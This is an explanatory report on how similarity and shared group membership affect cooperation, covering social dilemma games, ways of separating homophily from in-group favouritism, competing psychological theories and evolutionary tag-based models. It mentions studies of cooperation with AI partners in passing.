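# How similarity and shared group membership affect cooperation, with people and with machines

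## What cooperation, homophily and in-group favouritism mean

In psychology and economics, cooperation means giving something up so that someone else benefits, usually by more than the giver loses. People cooperate a great deal, even with strangers, but they tend to give more to compatriots than to foreigners and more to supporters of their own party than to opponents. Experimenters have produced the same bias in groups they had created by lot a few minutes earlier. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, warn that this bias may hamper work that needs many countries at once, such as containing a pandemic.

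An in-group is a social group that a person belongs to, and an out-group is one that they do not. In *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of the experimental research, Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) count any collection of people who see themselves as members of the same category as a social group, so both a nation and the owners of a brand of phone qualify. In-group favouritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than members of other groups.

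When similar people cooperate, favouritism is only one possible reason. Everyone may cooperate more with a certain kind of partner, whether or not they resemble that partner. Or similar people may have sought each other out, and would have treated anyone else just as well.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

Most of the evidence comes from simple games that participants play for points, which the experimenter often converts into money. The standard one is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used the following payoffs, with the participant's points listed first.

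| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| Participant defects | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

If the partner cooperates, the participant gets 100 points by defecting and 70 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the participant gets 30 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns 30 points more on average, whatever the participant believes the partner will do. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 30 each, when they could have had 70 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither player gains by changing their choice alone.

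A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. In an example from Karpus and colleagues, two cars approach each other beside a broken-down truck. Both can pass quickly if both slow down, but each driver would rather keep going while the other brakes.

The argument for defecting holds for a single meeting. Players who meet repeatedly can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so cooperating now can benefit them later. Many experimenters therefore have participants play only once with each partner. Some also replace the two options with a sliding scale. Romano and colleagues gave each player ten units of money, let them pass any number of units to their partner, and doubled every unit passed. Two players who gave everything ended with 20 units each, two who gave nothing kept ten each, and a player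 who kept everything while the partner gave everything ended with 30.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member decides how much to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the contents and shares them equally. If the experimenter doubles the pot and the group has four members, each point contributed produces two points for the group but returns only half a point to the person who gave it.

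In the trust game, the players move one after the other. In the version Karpus and colleagues used, the first player either ends the game with 30 points each or lets the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first player nothing.

In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with a recipient, who must accept the division. Because the recipient cannot respond, the dictator's generosity depends little on what they expect the recipient to do. Everett and colleagues therefore treat the game as a fairly direct measure of how much the giver cares about the recipient.

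The stag hunt resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma without the temptation to defect. If defecting against a cooperator earned 60 points instead of 100, and the other payoffs stayed the same, a player who was sure the partner would cooperate would do best to cooperate too. Cooperating would still be risky, because a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, it is the better choice only if the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to cooperate.

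In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the stag hunt, each player's earnings depend on what the others do. The dictator game lacks this mutual dependence.

### Choice and belief

A player who cares only about points does best by defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever they believe about their partner. These beliefs matter in practice because most people also care about other things. Many dislike coming out ahead of someone who has treated them well, which economists call advantageous inequity aversion. Suppose that, for one player, this discomfort is as bad as losing 40 points. Earning 100 points by defecting against a cooperator is then worth only 60 to that player, less than the 70 from mutual cooperation. For that player, the game is now the stag hunt just described, and they will cooperate with a partner who seems reliable and defect against one who does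 not.

Two people can therefore defect for different reasons. One expects the partner to cooperate and takes advantage, which is exploitation. The other expects the partner to defect and wants to avoid ending up with nothing, which is distrust. Because their choices look identical, the experimenter has to ask what they expected. Romano and colleagues asked after each decision. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had participants enter their own choice and predict their partner's in every round. Someone who cooperates and predicts cooperation is aiming for mutual benefit. Someone who cooperates while predicting defection is acting on principle or has made a mistake, and Bazazi and colleagues label this "irrational cooperation".

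The participants were 402 people in the United Kingdom. In about 70 per cent of the cases where they defected against a partner labelled as human, they had predicted that the partner would defect. In the other 30 per cent or so, they had predicted cooperation. By this measure, distrust was the more common motive.

This method cannot always identify a participant's motive. Someone who defects and predicts defection may have been willing to cooperate with a partner they trusted, or may simply want the points and would have defected anyway. People may also predict a partner's defection partly to excuse their own. It is safer to infer exploitation when someone defects while predicting cooperation. The trust game is a cleaner test of exploitation. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust cannot explain a decision to take the 100 points.

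The percentage of defectors who are exploiters, meaning that they defect while expecting cooperation, also misleads when expectations differ between partners. In a hypothetical group of 100 participants, 40 expect their partner to cooperate and 60 expect defection. If a quarter of the 40 and four-fifths of the 60 defect, 10 of the 58 defectors are exploiters, or 17 per cent. If 80 participants expect a second partner to cooperate and the same proportions defect, 20 of the 36 defectors are exploiters, or 56 per cent. The percentage rises only because more participants expect the second partner to cooperate. Willingness to exploit is better measured by the share who defect among those expecting cooperation, which is a quarter in both cases.

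A related problem is that a participant who always predicts defection adds to the count of distrustful defections even if the predictions never affect their choices. To account for this, Bazazi and colleagues shuffled the recorded choices and predictions a hundred times, which broke any link between the two, and compared the real counts with the shuffled ones.

### Choosing similar partners and treating them better

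Homophily is the tendency of similar people to associate, so it concerns whom a person meets. Currarini and Mengel (2016), in *Identity, homophily and in-group bias*, separate it from in-group bias, their term for treating people who share one's social identity more favourably. This bias, also called in-group favouritism, concerns how a person treats others after meeting them.

Records of everyday behaviour often cannot separate homophily from in-group favouritism. In a village with two religious communities, for example, people might lend tools almost entirely within their own community. A tally of loans would look the same whether they refuse outsiders who ask or live on separate streets and lend to any neighbour who asks.

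Experimenters can separate homophily from in-group favouritism in a laboratory because they control the matching. Currarini and Mengel assigned partners to some participants and let others choose between a partner from their own group and one from the other group. Participants with assigned partners showed strong in-group bias. Those who could choose showed strong homophily, but their bias in how they treated partners was smaller or absent. The experimenters found that selection of the most biased people into same-group matches could not account for this difference. Favouritism measured with assigned partners may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave when they choose their own.

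Researchers use these terms loosely. Bazazi and colleagues write "homophily" when participants cooperate more with similar partners whom the experimenters have assigned, which this report would class as treatment rather than association. Other researchers speak of parochialism. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* uses the word for avoidance of other groups, greater trust in people who are socially close, favouritism in sharing out money or jobs, and permission to harm. The long-standing Bogardus social distance scale measures avoidance by recording whether a respondent would accept a member of another group as a relative by marriage, a friend, a neighbour and so on.

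### Favouring insiders and derogating outsiders

Suppose participants cooperate with 60 per cent of in-group partners and 45 per cent of out-group partners. The gap could mean that they cooperate unusually often with their own group. It could also mean that they cooperate with most people 60 per cent of the time and less often with this out-group. The second pattern is out-group derogation, which means treating members of another group worse than unclassified strangers.

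Telling favouritism from derogation requires a partner about whom participants know nothing relevant. If they cooperate with 45 per cent of such strangers, the same rate as for the out-group, the whole gap is favouritism. If they cooperate with 60 per cent, the same rate as for the in-group, it is all derogation. A figure in between means some of each. Romano and colleagues paired each participant with compatriots, people from other named countries and people of unstated nationality, and found that the gap came from favouring compatriots. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) reached the same conclusion for groups in general in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of many experiments.

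The unclassified stranger is an imperfect baseline because participants may assume that an unlabelled partner is a foreigner or a compatriot. Romano and colleagues concede that the Prisoner's Dilemma is not ideal for studying a motive to harm. The worst a player can do to a partner is give nothing, and declining to help an outsider does not show a wish to hurt one.

Other games let players help their own group without harming another. In one devised by Halevy and colleagues and described by Everett and colleagues, members of a group can contribute to a pool that benefits only their own side, or to one that gives their side the same benefit and takes an equal amount from each member of the rival side. Participants strongly preferred the harmless pool. *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* describes a general pattern in which "ingroup love" is not equal to "outgroup hate", and people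 are quick to favour insiders but reluctant to harm outsiders.

People can also compete harder against their own group than against outsiders. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) reports a contest in which an attacker spends money to seize what a defender has, and the defender spends money to keep it. All the spending is wasted, so cooperating means spending nothing. Participants from 51 countries spent more, in both roles, against their compatriots than against foreigners or strangers. Favouring one's own group in a cooperation game therefore does not guarantee treating it more gently in a competitive one.

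### How large is a difference?

Experiments use different games and scales, so researchers compare their results with a standardised measure, Cohen's d. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical individual falls from the average. If participants give 5.5 coins out of ten to in-group partners and 4.5 to out-group partners, and the standard deviation is 2.5 coins, d is 1 divided by 2.5, or 0.4. If individual gifts varied twice as much, the same one-coin gap would give a d of 0.2. For yes-or-no choices, cooperation rates of 55 and 45 per cent correspond to a d of about 0.2. The usual rule of thumb is that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

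Balliet and colleagues pooled many studies and found an average in-group favouritism of 0.32 standard deviations. That is about the same as people cooperating 58 per cent of the time with insiders and 42 per cent with outsiders. If the amounts given followed bell curves, a random gift to an insider would be larger than a random gift to an outsider about 59 times in 100.

A d describes averages and can hide a lot of variation between people. The 42-nation experiment produced a d of 0.22. Romano and colleagues reanalysed its data in their paper on contests and found that 48 per cent of participants had given more to compatriots than to others, 32 per cent had given less and 20 per cent had given both the same. Each person made only twelve decisions, so some of those who seemed to prefer foreigners were probably just inconsistent, but the small average difference still does not mean that everyone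 slightly favoured compatriots.

### Two kinds of participant, two kinds of partner

In-group favouritism is easy to confuse with a general preference for one kind of partner. To tell the two apart, an experiment needs participants and partners from both groups. The invented figures below give the percentage of nurses and teachers who cooperate in two towns, with equal numbers in every pairing.

| Participants | North, nurse partner | North, teacher partner | South, nurse partner | South, teacher partner |
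|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 70 | 50 | 75 | 45 |
| Teachers | 60 | 40 | 55 | 45 |

In the northern town, nurses and teachers both cooperate 20 points more with nurses than with teachers. This is a partner effect, a difference due to the kind of partner, whoever the participant is. Nurses are also 10 points more cooperative than teachers with either partner, which is a participant effect. These two effects account for all the differences, so similarity has no effect here. An experimenter who recruited only nurses would still find them 20 points more cooperative with fellow nurses, and might wrongly report in-group favouritism.

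People may cooperate more with one group whether or not they belong to it. In all three experiments of *Social overshadowing*, participants were more likely to cooperate with female than with male partners (55.9 against 50.5 per cent in the first), and the participant's own gender did not significantly change the gap. The samples were small, between 46 and 96 people, so the experiments could have missed a modest similarity effect.

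Similarity does matter in the southern town. The similarity effect is the average of the two matched pairings minus the average of the two mixed ones, which is (75 + 45)/2 − (45 + 55)/2, or 10 points. The same calculation for the northern town gives zero. Southern teachers still cooperate more with nurses than with each other, so a similarity effect can exist in a group that does not favour its own members. The four figures are also not enough to identify which group is responsible for the effect. They are equally consistent with a town where nurses favour their own profession and teachers do not, and with one where everyone prefers nurses by 20 points and their own profession by 10.

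Measuring a similarity effect requires the right baseline. In the northern town, nurses cooperate 60 per cent of the time, people cooperate with nurse partners 65 per cent of the time, and the overall rate is 55 per cent. If similarity had no effect, nurses would cooperate with other nurses 60 + 65 − 55, or 70, per cent of the time, which they do. For each pairing of men and women, Bazazi and colleagues used a weighted average of the participants' rate and the partners' rate as the baseline. Applied here, that method gives 62.5 per cent, so nurses appear to favour one another by 7.5 points even though similarity has no effect in this town.

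## Theories of why people cooperate more with similar partners

Everett and colleagues divide explanations of in-group favouritism into those based on preferences and those based on beliefs. In preference explanations, people care more about how a partner fares when they share a group. In belief explanations, people don't care more about members of their own group but expect better treatment from them. Evolutionary models address how a habit of helping similar partners could survive when helping puts the helper at a disadvantage.

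A simple game makes the theories easier to compare. Each of two players can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. If both give, each gains 2 points, and if neither gives, both stay at zero. If only one gives, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 3. Biologists write b for the benefit and c for the cost, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever b is larger than c.

### Social identity theory

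The social psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory in the 1970s. A social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group, together with the value and emotion they attach to belonging. In Everett and colleagues' account, people sort themselves and others into categories. Someone who thinks of herself as a nurse then comes to see herself more as an interchangeable example of a nurse than as a unique individual, which theorists call depersonalisation. The group's interests become partly her own, so helping another nurse is a little like helping herself. She also wants the group to compare well with other groups, because it is now part of her self-image and she wants to think well of herself.

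Caring about fellow group members can conflict with wanting the group to come out ahead. People who care about fellow members want them to have as much as possible, but people who want the group to come out ahead may accept less for its members if outsiders get even less.

Suppose a giver who cares about the partner values each point the partner receives as much as w points of their own. If the giver gives up c points and the partner receives b, giving is worthwhile when w × b is more than c, or w is more than c/b. In the game above, c/b is one third, so a person who puts a weight of 0.4 on insiders and 0.2 on outsiders will give to insiders and refuse outsiders. This calculation does not depend on what the partner will do, what the partner knows or who is watching. Telling people which category they belong to should therefore be enough to produce favouritism, even among anonymous participants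 who will never meet.

In the full theory, competing with another group is only one way to protect a positive identity. Members of a low-status group may instead leave it, disown it, or find a new basis for comparison that favours it. Their choice depends on whether they see the boundary between the groups as easy to cross, and the difference in status as stable and legitimate. Everett and colleagues point out that experimenters who use economic games have mostly studied competition and often ignored these conditions. The qualifications make the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because participants who show no favouritism may have protected their identity in another way.

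If identity drives favouritism, people who identify more strongly with a group should favour it more. De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022), in *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, report that in social dilemmas, how strongly people identify with their group often does not predict how much they favour it. They conclude that identification results from cooperation within a group rather than causing it.

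The sociologist Brent Simpson proposed a narrower version of the theory in 2006. In his model, sharing a group reduces greed, the motive for exploiting a partner, but does not change fear, or distrust. The effect should be clearest when a player has nothing to fear from a partner, so *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* tests the model with a dictator game. The model implies that givers in that game will favour members of their own group whether or not recipients know the giver's group.

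### Bounded generalized reciprocity

In Tajfel's early experiments, participants divided points among other people and could not give any to themselves, which seemed to rule out self-interest. The psychologist Jaap Rabbie and his colleagues objected that each participant's earnings still depended on what the others gave them, so participants who assumed that group members would favour each other had a selfish reason to do the same. The general form of this argument is that people favour anyone they depend on, whether or not they share a group. The bounded form adds that people expect mainly members of their own group to return favours.

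The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi built a theory on this bounded form. *The group heuristic* begins with the difference between direct and generalized exchange. In direct exchange, Anna helps Ben because Ben helps Anna. In generalized exchange, Anna helps Ben and later gets help from Carla, who may never have received anything from Anna. A person could abuse generalized exchange by accepting help from everyone and giving none. Reputation guards against this because, if members help only those with a record of helping, a person who refuses a fellow member risks losing the help of the rest.

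This does not explain favouritism in a laboratory, where participants are anonymous and the groups dissolve within the hour. Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social exchange and solidarity*, argue that people follow the reputation-building strategy by default whenever they face a group situation, because refusing by mistake is worse than helping by mistake. Helping when nobody would have noticed a refusal wastes only what the person gave, whereas refusing when word gets around may lose them the group's help for a long time. Suppose that a person gives up 1 point by helping and would lose 20 by being excluded. Helping is then the better choice whenever the chance that refusing leads to exclusion is above one in 20. A person who helps insiders unless reputation plainly cannot matter will sometimes help needlessly, but will avoid the larger loss.

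As Imagawa et al. (2026) explain, the theory also holds that people treat a Prisoner's Dilemma with an insider as an assurance game, a close relative of the stag hunt, and so cooperate if they expect their partner to. According to the theory, they expect cooperation from insiders but not from outsiders.

The theory can be tested against social identity theory. Suppose Anna knows that she and Ben belong to the same group, but also knows that Ben does not know which group she is in. Ben cannot treat her as a fellow member, so she has no special reason to expect his cooperation, and she cannot build a reputation with him as a loyal member. If favouritism depends on reciprocity, Anna should treat Ben as she would an outsider, whereas if it depends on identity, she should still favour him. Yamagishi and his colleagues have repeatedly tested this, and favouritism usually disappeared, although men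 in single-sex groups kept some of it in the 2009 experiment.

The theory also predicts that participants will treat outsiders and people of unknown membership alike, because both are outside the system of exchange. Favouritism would then consist of extra help for insiders, with no extra harshness towards the other group. The theory further implies that favouritism will be stronger when people's earnings depend on one another than when one person hands out money.

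Imagawa and colleagues tested the theory with the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is already the best outcome, so players do not need a shared group to make it attractive. If participants still favour insiders, the theory predicts that they also expect more cooperation from insiders. Imagawa et al. found both. However, their participants also cooperated less with outsiders than with unclassified strangers, which the theory does not predict. Social identity theory does not easily explain this either, because the reluctance was associated with low expectations of outsiders and not with lower regard for them.

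The theory is hard to test because it treats the strategy as a default. If anonymous participants favour insiders, the theory can say they are following the default, and if they do not, it can say they noticed that reputation could not matter. It makes a firm prediction only when the experimenter decides beforehand what would make the default pointless, as in the case of Anna and Ben.

### Expecting a similar partner to make the same choice

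Both theories could apply to people who have nothing in common but a label. The psychologist Ilan Fischer's theory of subjective expected relative similarity starts instead from how alike two people are. In this theory, a player estimates the probability, p, that the partner will make the same choice. The standard letters for the payoffs are T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R for the reward for mutual cooperation, P for the punishment for mutual defection and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone.

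A cooperator whose partner makes the same choice gets R, and one whose partner does not gets S. A defector whose partner makes the same choice gets P, and one whose partner does not gets T. The expected payoffs are:

- Cooperating: R × p + S × (1 − p)
- Defecting: P × p + T × (1 − p)

Cooperating is worth more when R × p + S × (1 − p) exceeds P × p + T × (1 − p). Collecting the terms in p on one side gives p × (T − S + R − P) > T − S, so the player should cooperate when

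p > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5/(5 + 2), or about 0.71. If the player thinks the partner is 80 per cent likely to make the same choice, cooperating yields an average of 2.4 points and defecting 1.8. At 60 per cent, cooperating yields 1.8 and defecting 2.6. The payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0 in Karpus and colleagues' game give the same threshold. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 in the textbook game lowers the threshold to 5/8, or 0.625. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 1, because T − S is always larger than R − P.

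In Fischer's formula, p is the probability that the two players choose alike, which differs from a player's confidence that the partner will cooperate. In the earlier stag hunt, with payoffs of 70, 60, 30 and 0, the usual calculation favours cooperating only if the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to cooperate, whereas Fischer's formula favours it only if the players are more than 60 per cent likely to choose alike. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives a lower expected payoff however confident the player is that the partner will cooperate, but under Fischer's formula it gives a higher one if p is large enough.

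On this theory, sharing a nationality, taste or way of speaking affects cooperation because players take it as a clue that their partner thinks as they do. A label that plainly reveals nothing about a person, such as one assigned by coin toss, should have little effect unless participants read something into it. A partner from the same group who visibly thinks differently should lose the advantage of membership. The theory also gives no reason to favour anyone in a dictator game, because the recipient makes no choice that could match the giver's.

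The psychologist Joachim Krueger argues that people might reason in this way because of social projection, the tendency to expect others to think and act as they do. Players who project expect their partner to make whichever choice they are considering, so they mostly compare 3 points each for cooperating with 1 point each for defecting, and cooperation looks better. Krueger also argues that people project more strongly onto insiders than onto outsiders. If a player expects insiders to match their choice 80 per cent of the time and outsiders 60 per cent of the time, the 0.71 threshold falls between the two. The player will then cooperate with insiders and defect against outsiders, even without liking insiders more or worrying about reputation.

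### The objection that a choice does not cause its match

In Fischer's formula, the partner cooperates with probability p if the player cooperates and 1 − p if the player defects. But the two players decide separately, and neither can influence the other, so a critic will insist on using the same probability, q, in both cases. Cooperating is then worth 3q points and defecting 1 + 4q, which is always more. Against a like-minded partner who is 80 per cent likely to cooperate, cooperating earns 2.4 points on average and defecting 4.2. On this view, learning that a partner is similar, and therefore trusting, only makes exploiting them more profitable.

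One reply is that cooperating can be rational even if the player's choice has no causal influence on the partner's. Imagine a player whose partner is an exact duplicate, with the same information and the same habits of reasoning. The duplicate will do whatever the player does, so they will either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 point each. Supporters of evidential decision theory hold that people should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so they recommend cooperating with the duplicate. Supporters of causal decision theory answer that the duplicate's choice does not depend on the player's, and that defecting earns the player more whichever choice the duplicate makes.

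Even if one accepts the argument for cooperating with an exact duplicate, it weakens as the partner becomes less similar. Much of what two similar people share is background and inclination, and people usually have some idea of their own inclinations before they act. A woman who already knows that she tends to cooperate has learnt most of what her choice could tell her about a similar partner. The argument justifies cooperation only if she learns more about her partner from her final choice, and enough to meet a demanding threshold.

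Krueger's theory describes how people reason, so it could be true even if they are wrong to treat their own choice as a clue about their partner's. Participants who cooperate do tend to predict that their partners will cooperate, as projection implies. But the same pattern would arise if people first formed an expectation and then matched it, or if defectors predicted defection to excuse their own choice. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change how similar the partner seems without changing how cooperative the partner seems, which is difficult with real groups.

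In a different defence, each player commits to a rule instead of choosing an action directly. The rule might be to cooperate with anyone whose rule is close enough to their own, and both players can see roughly how alike their rules are. A player who switches to always defecting makes the rules less alike and loses the partner's cooperation. Because the choice of rule influences the partner's behaviour, the causal objection no longer applies, and cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. The defence works only if the players can detect the similarity before they act and cannot easily fake it. The similarity also has to be in the rules themselves, so matching hats do not help if hats are unrelated to how people behave.

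### When cooperation can spread

If cooperators meet other cooperators often enough, they do better than defectors, whatever any of them believes. Cooperation can therefore evolve without anyone drawing inferences from their own choice.

De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group formation and the evolution of human social organization*, imagine a population of unrelated, self-interested people who meet at random. Nobody helps, because the helper loses c and gets nothing in return. De Dreu and colleagues add that if people help because they care about others, we still need to explain how that caring survives, since selfish people can exploit it.

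Suppose that a share x of the population are cooperators, who always pay c to give their partner b. With probability r, an individual meets a partner of their own type. Otherwise, they meet someone drawn at random from the whole population. Biologists call r the degree of assortment. The average payoffs are:

- Cooperator: b × [r + (1 − r) × x] − c
- Defector: b × (1 − r) × x

Cooperators' payoff minus defectors' payoff is r × b − c. Cooperators therefore do better, and spread, whenever r × b is greater than c, no matter how common they are at the start.

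Suppose a cooperator gives up c points to give its partner b points, while a defector gives nothing. Each player is paired with its own type with probability r, and otherwise with a random member of the population. Cooperators then do better than defectors when rb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must be more than one third. If r is 0.5 and a fifth of the population cooperates, cooperators average 0.8 points and defectors 0.3. If r is 0.2, cooperators average 0.08 and defectors 0.48, so cooperation dies out. The biologist W. D. Hamilton stated the rule for relatives in 1964, with r as genetic relatedness. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings, so with these payoffs a gene for helping full siblings would spread and one for helping half-siblings would not.

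The ratio c/b has now appeared twice, as the weight a giver must put on the partner's points for generosity to be worthwhile and as the assortment that cooperation needs in order to spread. Fischer's threshold contains it too. In this game T is 3, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −1, so p must be more than 4/6, or two thirds. At that threshold, a cooperator's partner has a two-thirds chance of cooperating and a defector's partner has a one-third chance. The difference between these chances is r, which here equals c/b, or one third. Fischer's rule has the same form as Hamilton's, with a person's judgement of similarity in place of actual assortment.

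In Hamilton's rule, however, r measures how likely partners are to share the tendency to help, not how alike they look. A visible mark is useful only while those who have it also help. Biologists call the extreme case a green beard, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its bearers both a green beard and a readiness to help others with green beards. A mutant that had the beard but didn't help would still receive help from the others. Any model in which cooperation depends on similarity has to explain what keeps such non-helpers from spreading.

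### Cooperation based on tags

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated a population of 100 agents that could not remember past encounters and knew nothing of each other's reputations. Each agent inherited a tag, which was a number between 0 and 1 that the others could see, and a tolerance, which was the largest difference in tags at which it would donate. An agent with tag 0.40 and tolerance 0.03 would donate to one with tag 0.42, but if the second agent's tolerance were 0.01, it would not donate in return.

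Each generation ran as follows:

1. Every agent met three others, chosen at random, and had a chance to donate to each. A donation cost the donor 0.1 and gave the recipient 1.
2. Every agent compared its total with that of another random agent, and the one with the higher total left an offspring with the same tag and tolerance.
3. Each offspring had a one-in-ten chance of getting a new random tag, and a one-in-ten chance of a small change in tolerance, typically about 0.01.

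The second step can also represent people copying the habits of someone more successful. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents donated in 73.6 per cent of encounters.

In a typical run, about 67 per cent of encounters led to a donation at first, because tolerances started high. Intolerant agents soon spread, since they received help from tolerant ones and gave little, and by generation 70 the donation rate had fallen to 43 per cent. By chance, a few small groups had similar tags and low tolerances. Their members helped one another and multiplied, until one cluster made up 75 to 80 per cent of the population.

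A dominant cluster did not last. When nearly all its members had the same tag, low tolerance brought little advantage, and random changes let average tolerance drift upwards, from 0.010 when a cluster became dominant to 0.027 at its end. A mutant with a slightly different tag and a very low tolerance could then receive help from its neighbours without helping them. Its descendants took over, and because they had inherited the same tag, they donated to each other. Cooperation fell and then recovered around the new tag. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (2003) solves a simplified version of the simulation mathematically and attributes these "tides of tolerance" to random changes that make intolerant agents tolerant more often than the reverse.

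The result depended heavily on the settings. Agents donated less than 5 per cent of the time with one or two encounters per generation, 74 per cent with three and 79 per cent with ten. The donation rate barely changed as the cost of donating rose from 0.05 to 0.3, then fell to 60 per cent at 0.4, 25 per cent at 0.5 and 2 per cent at 0.6. When the probability of copying a better-scoring neighbour depended on the size of the gap in scores, agents donated 49 per cent of the time with only one encounter per generation.

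Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, found a restriction in the rules of Riolo and colleagues' model. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags always had to donate to each other. Most agents in a cluster had identical tags and therefore could not cheat one another. When Roberts and Sherratt let tolerance fall just below zero, which made an agent refuse everyone, the donation rate dropped from 73.6 to 1.48 per cent. Agents with the same tag now faced an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and those that took donations without giving any became more common. Roberts and Sherratt concluded that Riolo and colleagues had built cooperation between similar agents into the model rather than deriving it.

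In their reply, Riolo and colleagues confirmed the new result but attributed it to how the critics had let refusers arise. Tolerances in the model are tiny, and any mutation that took one below zero produced an agent that never donated. About one in six tolerance mutations would do this to an agent with a tolerance of 0.01. Cooperation could still emerge when fewer refusers arose this way, or when refusal was a separate inherited trait, to an extent that depended on the number of encounters, how much donors gave up and how agents reproduced. Riolo and colleagues also argued that their critics had confused the stability of one cluster with the level of cooperation in the whole population. Refusers can destroy any particular cluster, but another with more reliable members may then grow in its place.

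The reply gives no donation rates for these modified versions, so it shows that cooperation is possible but not how robust it is. The criticism holds for the headline figure of 73.6 per cent, which depends on agents being unable to refuse others with the same tag. Both sides accept that a tag helps cooperators only while those who have it tend to donate. Riolo and colleagues suggest that this may depend on how easy the tag is to copy, and that an accent or a language would be harder to copy than most.

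### Neighbours, groups and the choice of company

In Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's 2006 model of ethnocentrism, agents can refuse to help others like themselves. The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid and interact only with agents on the four adjacent squares. Each agent has one of four colours and two rules for whether to help, one for neighbours of its own colour and one for neighbours of other colours. An agent may help everyone, nobody, only its own colour or only other colours. Hammond and Axelrod call agents that help only their own colour ethnocentric.

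In every round, each agent starts with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing. It loses one percentage point each time it helps a neighbour and gains three each time a neighbour helps it, the same costs and benefits as in the game above. Offspring settle on an empty square next to the parent and inherit its colour and rules, apart from rare mutations. Each agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying each round, and newcomers with random traits keep arriving. After 2,000 rounds, about three quarters of the agents were ethnocentric, compared with the quarter expected by chance.

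Helpers survive because selfish agents end up living beside their own selfish offspring. An agent that neither gives nor receives help has a 12 per cent chance of reproducing. A helper with four helpful neighbours of its own colour gains 12 percentage points from their help and loses 4 by helping them, so its chance is 20 per cent. A selfish mutant on the same square loses nothing, so its chance is 24 per cent. But its offspring settle beside it, and once two of its four neighbours are selfish, it gains only 6 points and its chance falls to 18 per cent. Agents in an entirely selfish patch have only the basic 12 per cent chance, and such patches lose ground to helpful ones. In the middle of a patch of its own colour, an agent that helps everyone does just as well as an ethnocentric one, which helps only its own colour. At the edge, it loses points by helping neighbours of other colours, many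 of whom give nothing back.

Location sustains cooperation in this model, as forced donation did in the earlier one. Offspring live near their parents, so neighbours of the same colour usually share a rule about helping. If agents met partners from all over the grid, a selfish mutant would not be surrounded by its own selfish offspring, and helpers would lose some of the protection they get from being grouped together. The model therefore suits communities that stay together over generations better than crowds of strangers.

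Feng Fu and colleagues published two models in 2012 that separate whom individuals meet from how they treat them. In their model of homophily, individuals differ in a visible trait and inherit a preference for meeting others who share it or others who do not. They do not choose whether to cooperate. The payoff from a meeting depends only on whether the two are alike, and natural selection acts on the preference. A preference for meeting similar others evolved under a wide range of conditions. People could therefore prefer to meet similar others without treating them any better.

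Fu and colleagues' model of in-group favouritism separates how individuals treat partners from which partners they prefer. Individuals belong to social sets, such as clubs or circles of friends, and can move between them. They can cooperate more or less with members of their own set than with outsiders. Others imitate successful individuals, copying both their behaviour and their membership, so people in the same set tend to behave alike. Cooperators therefore meet each other more often than they would by chance, which cooperation needs in order to spread. Earlier models often ruled out helping outsiders, but Fu and colleagues derived the conditions under which individuals come to help insiders more, without any fighting between groups. They also examined cases in which individuals could come to favour outsiders.

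De Dreu, Gross and Romano propose that similarity, homophily and the feeling of belonging result from cooperation. In their account, strangers first cooperate because they have something to gain from each other, and they return favours and seek out partners with good reputations. Those who keep dealing with each other then develop shared customs, signals and ways of speaking. This explains how groups form, which a theory that starts from group identity cannot do. Similarity can still affect cooperation later. De Dreu and colleagues suggest that once a custom or accent reliably marks out people who cooperate, others can use it as a shortcut for judging strangers.

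### What each theory predicts

An evolutionary model describes which rules spread over many generations, so it predicts behaviour in an experiment only if participants have inherited or learnt such a rule. The last row of the table assumes that they have. In the models of Riolo and colleagues and of Hammond and Axelrod, the rule depends only on what the giver can see of the recipient. The entries for Fischer and Krueger under the last heading are inferred from their theories. A partner who lacks information that the giver has is somewhat less likely to make the same choice.

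| Theory | Nobody can trace the choice to the giver | The partner makes no choice that affects the giver | The partner does not know the giver's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social identity theory | Favouritism persists | Favouritism persists | Favouritism persists |
| Bounded generalized reciprocity | Favouritism persists by default, but shrinks if reputation plainly cannot matter | Favouritism is weaker | Favouritism shrinks or disappears |
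| Subjective expected relative similarity and social projection | Favouritism persists | No favouritism | Favouritism is probably weaker |
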